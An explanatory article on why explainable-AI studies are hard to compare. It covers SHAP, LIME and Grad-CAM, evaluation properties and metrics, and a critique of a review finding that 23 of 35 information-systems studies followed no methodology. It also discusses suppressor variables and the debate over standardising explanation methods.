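# Why explainable-AI studies are hard to compare: missing shared methods in business, healthcare and security

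## What an explainable-AI study contains and when two can be compared

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of artificial-intelligence research that develops and tests ways to show why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rules from examples rather than having a programmer write them. In many modern models, those rules are millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Banks, hospitals and security teams use such models to score loans, read scans and flag intrusions, and they often have to explain the results to customers, doctors or analysts. Researchers have proposed many explanation methods but agree much less on how to judge them. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) lists the lack of standardized procedures among the field's open difficulties. Without shared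 procedures, two studies of the same method can report figures that readers cannot meaningfully compare.

### The parts of a study

An imaginary bank uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. For one applicant the estimate is 65%, compared with an average of 20% across all applicants, and the bank turns her down. A study of how to explain that decision begins with a task and data, in this case predicting default from a table of past loans with columns such as income, debt and time in the current job. The researchers train a model on the table, then choose an explanation method, which is the procedure that produces an explanation, and its settings. They evaluate the explanations, by calculation or with people, and write a report. Two teams can choose differently at every step, and any of these differences can change the final score.

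Some models need no separate explanation. If the bank's model adds up a handful of weighted factors, an analyst can read the reasons off the weights, and researchers call the model interpretable. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot follow or cannot see. Lundberg and Lee argue that explaining one requires a simpler model that approximates the original, and there are many ways to approximate it.

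Three explanation methods come up constantly. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, starts from the average prediction and divides the distance to the prediction in question among the features, that is, the model's inputs. For the rejected applicant it has 45 percentage points to share out: perhaps 25 for her debt, 15 for a job she has held for three months and 10 for a missed payment, less 5 for her savings. (The shares come from a game-theory formula that averages over every order in which the features could enter.)

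*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a model's prediction for a single case using only the model's inputs and outputs. It generates many variants of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the variants closest to the original case counting most. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

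Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applies to neural networks that process images. It finds the regions that raised the network's score for a given class and draws them as a coarse heatmap, only 14 by 14 cells for some common networks. It is useful for a chest X-ray but not for a table of loans.

All three methods have settings, and a report that names the method but omits its settings describes only part of the procedure. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so a SHAP user has to choose a reference value to stand in for an absent feature. For income, this could be the average income or incomes drawn from other applicants. A LIME user decides how many variants to generate, how fast their weight falls with distance, and how many features the explanation may name. A Grad-CAM user chooses which layer of the network supplies the map.

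Studies also differ in what they mean by "explanation". Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, use the word for the output, which presents, in terms people can understand, how a model reasons, works or behaves. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, use it for the procedure, so Grad-CAM is the explanation and the heatmap is the "explanans". It is safer to call the procedure an "explanation method" and its output an "explanation", because readers can otherwise easily mistake a finding about a few heatmaps for a finding about Grad-CAM.

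### Types of explanation

An explanation can cover one output or the whole model. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call the first kind local and the second global. A local explanation gives the reasons for a single decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. A global explanation describes general patterns, such as which features govern galaxy formation. The loan applicant wants a local explanation, while a regulator who suspects discrimination across the bank's whole loan book wants a global one. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter globally and not locally, or the reverse, so a good result for one kind of explanation does not carry over to the other.

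Explanations also differ in form. Dembinsky and colleagues sort them into five types, which for the loan might look like this:

| Type | What it consists of | For the rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for each input feature | Debt +25 points, short employment +15, missed payment +10, savings −5 |
| Concept | The weight of a higher-level idea found inside the model | "Unstable income", which no single column records, counted against her |
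| Example | Real or constructed cases, including counterfactuals: the smallest change that would alter the outcome | With €4,000 less debt, the model would have approved her |
| Simple surrogate model | A readable model that imitates the black box, everywhere or near one case | If debt exceeds 40% of income and the job is under a year old, refuse |
| Text | A justification in ordinary language | A paragraph on why her debt is high for someone new in a job |

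The types overlap. LIME builds a small surrogate and reports its weights as a feature attribution, so it belongs in two rows. Nauta and colleagues use fourteen categories instead of five and have no separate category for counterfactuals, so two reviews could count the same papers and report different totals. The types also have no common scale. Whether "+25 points for debt" is better than "owe €4,000 less" depends on what the applicant is supposed to do with it.

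### Properties, metrics and levels of evaluation

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) distinguishes a property, which is a quality an explanation should have, from a metric, which is the procedure that turns the property into a number. It describes the mapping between them as "neither unique nor exact".

Fidelity and plausibility are the properties that people most often confuse. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with what people expect or know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". This explanation was implausible because those words have nothing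 to do with religion, but it very probably reflected what the classifier did, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone grading explanations on plausibility would have marked this one down for exposing a bad model.

Deletion, a popular fidelity metric, replaces the features that the explanation ranks highest, one after another, and measures how fast the model's confidence falls. For the loan, a researcher would fill in an average debt, then an average time in the job, and record how fast the 65% drops. Gipiškis and Kurasova note that the score is highly sensitive to the replacement value. The score can also mislead when features overlap. If total debt and monthly repayments carry nearly the same information, replacing one leaves the other in place, so the estimate hardly changes and a correct explanation scores badly.

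Two studies can use the same name for different measurements. Stefanowski defines fidelity as agreement between the predictions of a surrogate and those of the original model, a measure that Nauta and colleagues classify under completeness. Dembinsky and colleagues use fidelity to mean that the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. A surrogate that rejected the same applicants as the bank's model, but for different reasons, would have high fidelity by Stefanowski's definition and low fidelity by Dembinsky's.

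Evaluations also differ in who takes part. Doshi-Velez and Kim set out three levels, which most later work has adopted. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with experts doing their real task. For example, loan officers decide on actual applications with and without explanations, and researchers count the errors the officers catch. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, usually with lay participants. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or say what change to the input would change the output. Functionally-grounded evaluation, or computed evaluation, involves no people and uses a metric such as deletion as a proxy for quality.

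Each level costs less than the one before it and gives less direct evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed evaluation most appropriate once tests with people have validated the kind of model or measure in use, and they ask that the claim match the evaluation. A paper that claims to improve lending decisions needs data on lending decisions; a deletion score cannot support that claim. But among 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, Nauta and colleagues found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look convincing, and one in five ran a test with users. The label "human-grounded" may not show who took part, since Dembinsky and colleagues use it for tests with laypeople and for tests with experts.

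### Three strengths of comparability

Two studies are weakly comparable when they have the same research question. Suppose two teams test whether SHAP helps loan officers find mistaken rejections. One team counts the mistakes officers find, and the other asks officers whether SHAP made the mistakes easier to find. A reader can tell little more than whether the two results agree in direction.

The studies are more comparable when they also measure the same thing in the same way. If both teams count mistakes found, use cases of similar difficulty, and compare the results with those of officers working without explanations, then a gain of 10 percentage points in one study can be compared directly with a gain of 4 in the other.

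This is hard to arrange even within a single study. Stefanowski reports a survey in which Zofia Frackowiak, then a master's student, asked people to choose the best heatmaps from three explanation methods. The available programs drew their heatmaps so differently that respondents in the pilot were confused, so Frackowiak converted all the heatmaps to one format before collecting 148 responses. If three teams had each tested one method with its default graphics, their results would have reflected the drawing style as well as the method.

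The strongest form of comparison combines the results into one estimate. This is called pooling, and it is usually done by meta-analysis, which Deeks, Higgins and colleagues define in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* as the statistical combination of results from two or more separate studies. If the 10-point gain came from 200 officers and the 4-point gain from 400, a crude average weighted by headcount gives 6 points. A proper analysis would weight each result by its precision and examine why the two differ. Deeks and colleagues, writing for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warn that meta-analyses can seriously mislead, for reasons that include variation across studies.

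Whether two studies can be compared also depends on the type of outcome each one records. In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) treat identifying the type of data as a key early step and distinguish several types, including two-way outcomes, numerical quantities and ordered scales. "Found the mistake or did not" is a two-way outcome and "rated the explanation 5 out of 7" is a point on an ordered scale, so averaging the two gives a meaningless number.

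### Reproducible is not the same as comparable

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent computational results from the same data, code and conditions. For AI research, *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) defines it as an independent team's ability to get the same results with the same method, using the original team's documentation. Both definitions are about repeating a single study.

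A study can be reproducible without being comparable with any other. For example, a team might publish its loan data, its code and every setting, but score its new explanation method with its own "clarity index", which combines the number of features in an explanation with the share that the team considers sensible. Anyone who runs the code gets the same score, 0.83. But the score can't be compared with anything, because no other study uses the index, the team scored no other method with it, and nobody knows what counts as a good value. Two studies can also be comparable without being reproducible, for example if both test the same question on loan officers with the same measure, but neither bank can release its customers' records.

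Replicability is closer to comparability. The National Academies define it as consistent results across studies that ask the same question, each with its own data. Judging that consistency requires measures that mean the same thing in each study.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audits published scores of AI models in general, not explanation studies, and assesses reproducibility and comparability separately. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the evaluation. Comparison was rarely possible because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark each had scores from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model in 181 groups, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold, so the evaluations evidently differed in ways other than the named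 metric.

### The order of checks

Readers comparing two studies can save work by first checking whether both address the same question. If one is about explaining a rejection to an applicant and the other is about auditing the model for a regulator, the remaining checks are pointless. The next check is whether the studies used the same settings, which include the data, the model, and the choices the explanation method leaves to its user, such as the reference value and the number of samples. After that, readers can compare the metrics by their formulas, since metrics with the same name may be calculated differently.

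If either study tested people, the reader has to find out who they were and what they did. In Frackowiak's survey, respondents who had used XAI methods before tended to prefer a different method from those who hadn't, so two samples with different mixes of experience could have favoured different methods. The last step is combining the results, which requires outcomes of the same type, the same comparison condition, and enough detail about the uncertainty of each result to decide how much weight to give it.

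## The review of 35 studies that found no shared method

Welsch and Kowalczyk (2023), in *Designing Explainable Predictive Machine Learning Artifacts*, found 35 studies that had built a prediction tool and explained its predictions. Of these, 12 followed some existing methodology and 23 followed none. They call the studies "highly heterogeneous, which hampers comparing their results", and propose their own procedure as a remedy. Both authors work in information systems, a discipline based mostly in business schools that studies how organisations use computing. That background affects which studies they found and what they count as a methodology.

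### How the review counted

On 17 April 2022 the two authors searched five databases for articles whose full text contained a term from each of five groups: machine learning or artificial intelligence, prediction, "black box", explanation or interpretation, and "design science", a research tradition in information systems. The search returned 1,501 articles, including 1,040 from Google Scholar and 387 from the library of the Association for Information Systems. The authors screened these by hand and kept 35 peer-reviewed studies that used a predictive model and explainable AI to build a prototype. Most of the articles they dropped either made predictions without explaining them or were not quantitative. Of the 35 studies, 27 had appeared since 2020.

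The paper lists the studies by field in its text and by methodology in a table. Put together, the two give this picture:

| Field, as the review labels it | Studies | Followed an existing methodology |
|---|---|---|
| Business process management | 7 | 5 |
| Security | 6 | 0 |
| Healthcare | 5 | 0 |
| Sales | 3 | 3 |
| Image recognition | 3 | 1 |
| Human resources | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 12 |

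The text and the table differ on one healthcare study. The table contains a 2020 paper by Kim, Srinivasan and Ram on predicting bone fractures, while the list by field cites a 2016 paper by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo on using examples to interpret models. The two references appear to have been mixed up because both begin with "Kim", but the healthcare total is five either way. The table also has no mark in the row for a 2020 study of fake financial news. Only 22 rows are marked "No methodology", and the figure of 23 in the text includes the blank one.

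The field labels are a bigger problem for anyone using the count. Judging by their titles, two of the six "security" studies deal with credit risk, two with fake news or fake reviews, one with text classification and one with marketing campaigns for shopping malls; none appears to be about malware or network intrusions. One of the "healthcare" studies is about protecting people's locations on social networks. The zeros in the table are therefore weak evidence about hospitals and almost no evidence about computer security. Later reviews of each field are a better guide.

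### What "methodology" means here

In this review, a methodology is a published sequence of steps for a whole project, from choosing the problem to judging the result, not a statistical technique or an explanation method. A study in the "none" group may have been done carefully, with a proper test set and sensible benchmarks, without following a named sequence. Kowalczyk himself co-wrote one of the 23, a 2022 paper on detecting machine-written reviews.

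The sequences come from two traditions. One is design science, in which researchers build an artefact, such as a program, a model or a way of working, and test whether it solves a practical problem. The project should also add to general knowledge. Welsch and Kowalczyk compared the six most commonly used design-science methodologies and found six phases among them: identifying a problem, designing a solution, building it, evaluating it, understanding it and publishing. None of the methodologies was designed for machine learning, so they have no step for explaining a model.

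Data-mining procedures have the opposite gap. Welsch and Kowalczyk base their own procedure partly on three others, but papers in their sample combined design science with CRISP-DM, the Cross Industry Standard Process for Data Mining. A group of companies including DaimlerChrysler and the software maker SPSS developed it in the late 1990s. Wirth and Hipp describe its six phases in *CRISP-DM*. A bank building a loan model would decide what to predict and why (business understanding), look through its records (data understanding), clean them (data preparation), train models (modelling), check the result against the business goal (evaluation) and put the model to use (deployment). The phases cover the technical work well, but they include no separate phase for explaining the model and leave out the contribution to knowledge that a journal expects.

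Three of the 35 papers combined the two traditions. Bohanec, Robnik-Šikonja and Kljajić Borštnar (2017), in *Organizational Learning Supported by Machine Learning Models Coupled with General Explanation Methods*, built a tool that predicts whether a sale to a business customer will go through. Decision-makers tend to distrust forecasting software, so the team chose action design research, a form of design science in which users help to develop the artefact. They followed CRISP-DM to build the model, choosing 23 attributes of a sales opportunity and comparing five kinds of model. For several months, the company's sellers made forecasts, then revised them after seeing the model's predictions and those of a consultant who used the model with its explanations. The team reports that the sellers' forecasts improved. The same team's *Decision-making framework with double-loop learning through interpretable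 black-box machine learning models* (2017) covers the same sales-forecasting work, so two of the three papers describe one case.

The third paper, *Design and deployment of an analytic artefact* (Asmussen, Jørgensen and Møller, 2022), describes work with a dairy cooperative that runs more than sixty plants. The researchers used action design research for the overall study and CRISP-DM for the tool, which they built at a blue-cheese plant with about 150 employees and then installed at a second plant.

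Of the other nine papers that followed a methodology, six adapted only design science and three used something else. One of those three, a 2016 paper by Müller and colleagues, introduces guidelines for analysing large data sets and demonstrates them, so it followed its own methodology.

### The proposed procedure, applied to Airbnb prices

Welsch and Kowalczyk merge the two traditions into five phases and add a step for explaining the model. They demonstrate the procedure on the rental site Airbnb.

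For problem identification, the team states a practical problem and its research questions. New hosts on Airbnb don't know what to charge and have no ratings to justify a price. The team asks how to design a tool that suggests a starting price, and what an explanation of the tool's model can teach about prices.

During conceptualization, the team defines what the tool should predict and sketches how it will work. Here the target is a home's average price per night. The authors rule out inputs that a new host lacks, such as the number of ratings. In their sketch, a host enters the details of a home and receives a suggested price with reasons.

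The implementation phase covers collecting data, preparing it and training models. The initial dataset, collected on 30 April 2020, had 2,500 homes, 50 from each of the 50 most populous US cities. Removing 388 homes because of missing values or duplication, and another 16 that cost more than $500 a night, left 2,096. The models were trained on 1,886 of these and tested on the other 210, using 47 features such as the number of beds, the distance to the city centre and the quality of the preview picture. The paper advises against techniques that combine several columns into an abstract one, since a host would learn nothing from an explanation that names such a feature.

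To evaluate the models, the team measured their accuracy on the homes it had set aside. Always guessing the median price gave an average error of $37.83 a night. The average error was $31.54 for linear regression, which is interpretable without a separate explanation, $30.11 for a neural network and $28.98 for a random forest. The most accurate model was XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. Its average error was $27.35, and it accounted for 39% of the variation in price. XGBoost is a black box that needs a separate explanation, and in this example its average error was about $4 a night lower than linear regression's.

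**Understanding.** The team explains the most accurate model, provided its features are interpretable. Using SHAP, the authors found that distance to the city centre mattered most, followed by population density, the number of guests a home can take and the city's population. The number of pictures came sixth. They then explained two individual predictions. The model predicted $215.56 for one home, against an actual average of $223.42, and $27.33 for the other, against $18.70. The authors call both predictions "fairly accurate", although the second is 46% too high.

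For the cheaper home, the authors use the SHAP scores to suggest uploading more pictures, improving the preview picture and showing a room other than the bedroom. They warn that SHAP finds associations, not causes. Homes that are expensive for other reasons may have more pictures, and the example includes no test of whether adding pictures lets a host charge more.

It also includes no test of the explanations. Evaluation comes before SHAP and covers only the accuracy of the predictions. The authors do not calculate fidelity or show an explanation to any host. They acknowledge that testing accuracy alone is "rather artificial", because a tool is useful only if people adopt it, but they make studies of real use optional, after the five phases are complete.

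### What a shared procedure would settle

If all 35 studies had followed these phases, readers could find the same facts in the same order in each: the problem, the prediction target, the source of the data, the split between training and test data, the benchmarks and the accuracy. They could tell much more quickly whether two studies address the same question. They could also see how good a model was before anyone explained it, which matters because the authors consider explanations of inaccurate models unreliable. A few of the recommendations concern the explanations themselves, such as normally calculating SHAP values on the training data.

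The procedure would leave open most of the choices that affect an explanation. The authors use SHAP as an example but allow other methods, and they give no rule for choosing SHAP's reference value. They name metrics for evaluating predictions but none for evaluating explanations. Suppose two teams follow all five phases with the same Airbnb data. One replaces the top-ranked features and measures how much the predicted price changes, while the other asks 30 hosts whether the explanation was helpful. Both teams have followed the procedure, but a reader can't tell which team's explanations were better.

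Two studies in the review's sample used nominally the same methodology but had no outcome in common. Bohanec's team and Asmussen's team both combined action design research with CRISP-DM. Bohanec's team looked at whether salespeople's forecasts improved, while Asmussen's team judged how well its tool connected to the plants' production software and stated that it did not base the evaluation on users' opinions.

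In an early application of CRISP-DM, a general procedure they helped develop, Wirth and Hipp used it at DaimlerChrysler for mailing campaigns aimed at people who might buy their first Mercedes. It worked well for planning, documentation and communication, but they found it "too abstract to describe repeatable processes" for the marketing staff who were to run later campaigns. They had to write a specialised version, with checklists for that task and templates for one software package. They also stress that projects can move back and forth between phases. A procedure that made explanation studies comparable would probably need the same kind of detail as the specialised version. For rejected loan applications, for instance, it would have to name the reference value, the metric and the task that loan officers perform.

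### How far the evidence supports the claim

The search covered only articles containing the words "design science". Few papers in medicine or computer science have reason to use the phrase, so the sample is essentially information-systems research. It is also small compared with the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues found by looking for new explanation methods. The finding that 23 of 35 studies followed no methodology therefore can't be generalised to all explainable-AI research. If anything, the search term should have favoured studies that follow a design-science methodology, since they are the most likely to mention it, yet only about a third of the sample followed any methodology. The review gives no rule for deciding whether a study followed a methodology and does not mention a second person checking the classifications.

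Welsch and Kowalczyk argue that the lack of a shared methodology makes studies harder to compare, but they did not measure this effect. They recorded which methodology each study used. They did not tabulate the explanation methods, settings, metrics or results, or try to compare any two studies. A direct test would check whether pairs of studies on the same question are easier to compare when they share a methodology.

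This sample has few, if any, such pairs. Its topics range from opioid overdoses to flight data and mall marketing, and the authors grant that some of the studies are so varied that they are "hardly comparable". They claim that a standard methodology would help with "similar studies". Sales is the only field in which every study followed a methodology, but two of its three papers come from the same project, so only one comparison is possible. The review supports a narrower conclusion than its wording suggests. Information-systems researchers who built explainable prediction tools up to early 2022 had no agreed way to organise their work, and this probably made their papers harder to compare.

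### What happened to the proposal

The procedure does not seem to be widely used. In mid-2024, the *Giacomo Welsch* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed the paper only as a preprint. Searches for the paper's title and authors turn up no study that adopted the procedure or repeated the count, though a citation index might reveal one.

Other researchers have proposed their own procedures. Two months before the review appeared, Pfeuffer, Baum and colleagues (2023) adapted action design research to machine learning and explanation in *Establishing an Action Design Research Process for Machine Learning Projects*. *Realising the promises of artificial intelligence in manufacturing by enhancing CRISP-DM* (2024) described CRISP-DM as widely used and added a phase for operating and maintaining the finished system. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning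 Workflow* (August 2025) proposed explaining every stage of an analysis, from the data to how results reach the user. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (August 2025) reported that the field still lacked complete, usable frameworks for designing explanations and proposed a new one.

A process model by Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, some of whom work at the carmaker BMW, covers evaluating explanations as well as developing them, so it comes closer to filling the gap in the Airbnb example. The team tried it on a system that helps staff decide goodwill claims. They checked the faithfulness and stability of the explanation method, and asked business specialists, claims assessors and IT experts whether the explanations increased their trust in the system.

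## Matching studies by question, reader and type of explanation

Two studies can follow the same reporting procedure and still address different questions, because they may differ in what they explain, to whom and for what use. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an explanation by its topic, the person who receives it, the means of producing it and the purpose it serves. Reviewers can match studies by comparing them on these four points.

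### The matching procedure

Put these questions to both studies, in this order, and stop at the first one where the answers differ.

1. What does the study explain: a single output, the whole model, or the thing in the world that the model predicts?
2. Who reads the explanation, and what does that person know about the subject and about machine learning?
3. What will the reader do with the explanation?
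4. What type of explanation does the reader get?

The topic of a question is easy to overlook. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The reason for the denial lies in the bank's model, while credit-worthiness depends on the applicant's finances, which the model may capture only through rough proxies.

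The same explanation can be useful to one reader and confusing to another. Martens and colleagues cite a SHAP explanation given to a lay applicant as an example of an incoherent explanation, although a credit analyst might find the same scores useful. They also list five purposes for explanations, including winning acceptance for a system, justifying single decisions and exposing faulty reasoning. A persuasive explanation could win acceptance without exposing any faults, so success at one purpose is not evidence of success at another.

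Different types of explanation support different statements. *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements* (2021) gives a loan example. SHAP and LIME provide evidence for "if the applicant doesn't have enough income, she won't get the loan", while a counterfactual provides evidence for "if she increased her income, she would get it". The measures for evaluating these explanations also differ. Stefanowski notes that the basic test of a counterfactual is whether the suggested change alters the decision. This test doesn't apply to SHAP scores because they don't suggest a change.

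Here is the procedure applied to three invented studies:

| | Loan officer | Radiologist | Malware analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Why the model rejected one application | Why the model flagged one chest X-ray | Which behaviours set a family of malware apart from harmless programs |
| Reader | Knows lending, not machine learning | Knows X-rays, not machine learning | Knows malware and some machine learning |
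| Use | Decide whether to overrule the rejection | Decide whether to overrule the finding | Write a detection rule that works without the model |
| Type | SHAP scores for named columns | Grad-CAM heatmap | SHAP scores averaged over many files |

The loan and malware studies both use SHAP, but they don't match because their explanations cover different topics. The loan officer needs to know what the model did. The analyst, one of several kinds of user in security, needs to know what malware does, because the rule has to catch files the model has never processed. The radiologist and malware studies also don't match, because they differ in topic too.

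The loan and radiologist studies match on question and reader, since both explain a single output to an expert who has to decide whether the model is wrong. They differ in the type of explanation, even though SHAP scores and heatmaps both count as feature attributions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) explain the difference in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, so when a heatmap highlights a kidney-shaped area, nobody knows whether the model recognised a kidney. A named value such as glucose has a clear meaning, and a clinician can judge whether it is a sensible reason. The loan officer can likewise dispute "debt: +25 points", while the heatmap shows the radiologist only where the model found something.

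When studies use different types of explanation, a reader can still make a weaker comparison. The reader could check whether explanations helped the experts in each study catch errors, but not whether SHAP is better than Grad-CAM.

### Two meanings of "which features matter"

Many studies describe their topic as "which features matter", which can mean two different things. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a small example that separates them. A model has to recover a signal from two inputs:

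x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

The model calculates x1 − x2, which recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 5 and the noise is 2, the inputs are 7 and 2, and the model's output is 7 − 2 = 5.

The model needs x2 because, without it, the best available estimate of the signal would be the contaminated 7. But x2 alone can't predict the signal, because the noise is unrelated to it. A noise value of 2 is as likely with a signal of −5 as with a signal of 5. Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable, meaning that it is unrelated to the outcome but improves a prediction by removing noise from another input.

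So x2 matters if the question is what the model uses, but not if it is what is related to the outcome. SHAP, in its usual form, measures what the model uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives each feature's score in a weighted-sum model as the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. If both averages are zero, x1 scores 7 and x2 scores −2, which add up to the output of 5. A deletion test would support the score for x2, since replacing its value of 2 with the average of 0 raises the output from 5 to 7.

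A method designed to answer the question about the outcome gives a different result. Gjølbye and colleagues extend a technique that scores each input by how closely the input varies with the model's output. Here the output is the pure signal, so x1 gets a positive score and x2 gets zero. Two careful studies of this model could therefore disagree about x2 and both be correct.

Suppressors also occur outside textbook examples. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a loan model that uses age only to correct other variables for the effects of age, so LIME might highlight age even though age does not predict default. Nobody knows how common such cases are. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says the practical effect is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields.

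In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) similarly conclude that feature-attribution methods can't all be measuring the same kind of importance, because they often give very different scores for the same prediction. By contrast, mathematicians in the 1930s proposed several definitions of a computable function that turned out to be equivalent, which was a good sign that the definitions captured one idea.

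### The argument for defining the problem first

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem with suppressors is part of a wider one. Researchers usually invent an algorithm and then look for uses for it. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, never defined which features LIME should highlight. Without such a definition, whatever LIME highlights counts as important, and nobody can show that an explanation is wrong.

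Haufe and colleagues want researchers to work in the opposite order, first finding out what information users need and defining that need as a formal problem. Researchers would then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on artificial data for which they know the right answer. Other qualities, such as robustness, would come last.

They also propose a condition called the statistical association property, under which a method should mark a feature as important only if that feature is statistically associated with the outcome. They consider this necessary for three common uses of explanations, namely checking models and data, making scientific discoveries, and deciding what to change in the real world. SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals fail the condition because they can give weight to suppressors.

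Other work suggests that the condition is too narrow. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several formal kinds of association. A doctor might ask whether a biomarker is related to a disease at all, whether the best possible prediction requires measuring it, or whether a particular set of other biomarkers could replace it. Each question needs a different score. In the signal example, x2 on its own is unrelated to the outcome, but once someone knows that x1 is 7, learning that x2 is 2 tells them that the signal is 5. This makes x2 important under an equally formal definition that takes x1 into account.

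Ewald and colleagues also give an example that is awkward for the statistical association property. In it, the outcome is 1 when two fair coins land differently and 0 when they match. Neither coin alone gives any information about the outcome, but together they determine it. A method that strictly followed the property would have to rate both coins as unimportant.

Haufe has since accepted that looking at features one at a time is not enough. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-glucose test. In their simplified formula, the reading starts at 85 and rises by 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten and by 40 if the patient has diabetes. Ignoring random variation, a reading of 125 points to diabetes if the patient skipped breakfast, but not if they ate 100 units of carbohydrate. Ordinary Shapley values, the quantities behind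 SHAP, therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, which a careless reader could mistake for a protective effect. Martin and Haufe's corrected version gives breakfast no importance, but it needs a diagram of what causes what, which generally can't be worked out from the data alone. Two studies using this version would need the same diagram for their scores to be comparable.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, had already taken a different view of such failures. They argue that explanation methods cannot be wrong, because each correctly describes some aspect of a model, and that the errors lie in how people interpret them. On this view, the score of −2 for x2 is accurate, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about the outcome. They also insist that every method should serve at least one stated purpose, so they agree with Haufe and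 colleagues that researchers should define the question before choosing a method.

Another objection is that the field is too young for formal foundations and that quick, imperfect methods already help practitioners. *Position* (2026), which argues for putting foundations first, replies that foundations need not be theorems about existing methods. They can be frameworks that set clear goals and tests for methods that don't exist yet. There is still a good case for defining the question first, despite all these objections. They do show that the statistical association property should not be a general requirement, although it remains a sensible test when someone wants to know which single features are related to the outcome.

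### Models called explainable without a test

Many papers don't test an explanation against any question. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, reviewed papers that applied a model to a practical problem, used an explanation method on the model and described it as explainable. They searched the Scopus database for papers from 2016 to 2022 that referred to SHAP or LIME. The search returned 487 papers, of which 286 were open access and 281 could be downloaded. They then excluded 94, mostly surveys, tutorials and papers that used no explanation method, which left 187.

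Of these, 152 papers (81%) did not evaluate the explanations and 35 (19%) did. The bar was low: any scientific experiment on the quality of the explanations counted, including a case study. The rate varied with the method:

| Method in the paper | Papers | Evaluated the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 102 | 10 (10%) |
| LIME | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Several methods combined | 19 | 6 (32%) |
| A new method | 49 | 16 (33%) |

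Researchers who proposed a new method tested it more often than those who used SHAP, perhaps because they had to show that their method worked, while an established one seems to need no further testing. But SHAP's popularity doesn't show that its scores suit a particular loan officer or doctor.

The sample excludes paywalled papers and those that mention neither SHAP nor LIME, and only one of the two authors read and classified the full texts. Some classifications may be wrong, but only a great many errors would reduce the 81% to a minority. Readers comparing studies therefore cannot assume that a paper with "explainable" in its title contains a result about explanations.

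### Whether one method can serve every purpose

One response to this disorder is to standardise. Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues at the Singapore company Dathena argue in *The Need for Standardised Explainability* (2020) that existing methods fail industry partly because nobody has standardised them. Privacy laws in several countries require companies to explain decisions to customers, but companies have no standard way to measure how explainable a model is.

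Free choice also leaves room for abuse. Haufe and colleagues cite the concern that developers can pick the faithfulness metric that makes their own method look good. Freiesleben and König complain that researchers judge rival methods by standards those methods were never designed to meet. A fixed method and metric would remove that temptation and at least put different teams' results on the same scale.

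The opposing view is that explanations differ because people need different things from them. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, say there is no agreement on the word "explainable" because several communities have different but compatible concerns. Freiesleben and König reject the idea of "one explanation technique to rule them all" and give an example in which two purposes conflict. A counterfactual that advises a rejected applicant on what to do next should leave out her age, because she can't become younger, but one that helps her contest the decision should be able to include it, because age discrimination may be her best argument.

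Chen and colleagues compared two versions of SHAP. One fills in an absent feature without regard to the other features, and the other fills in values that usually accompany them. The team trained a model on loans from the site LendingClub, then changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further when the rankings came from the version that ignores the links between features. The team then simulated patients' responses to a drug, using real gene measurements and making 40 of 1,000 genes the true causes. Here the version that accounts for the links found more of the 40.

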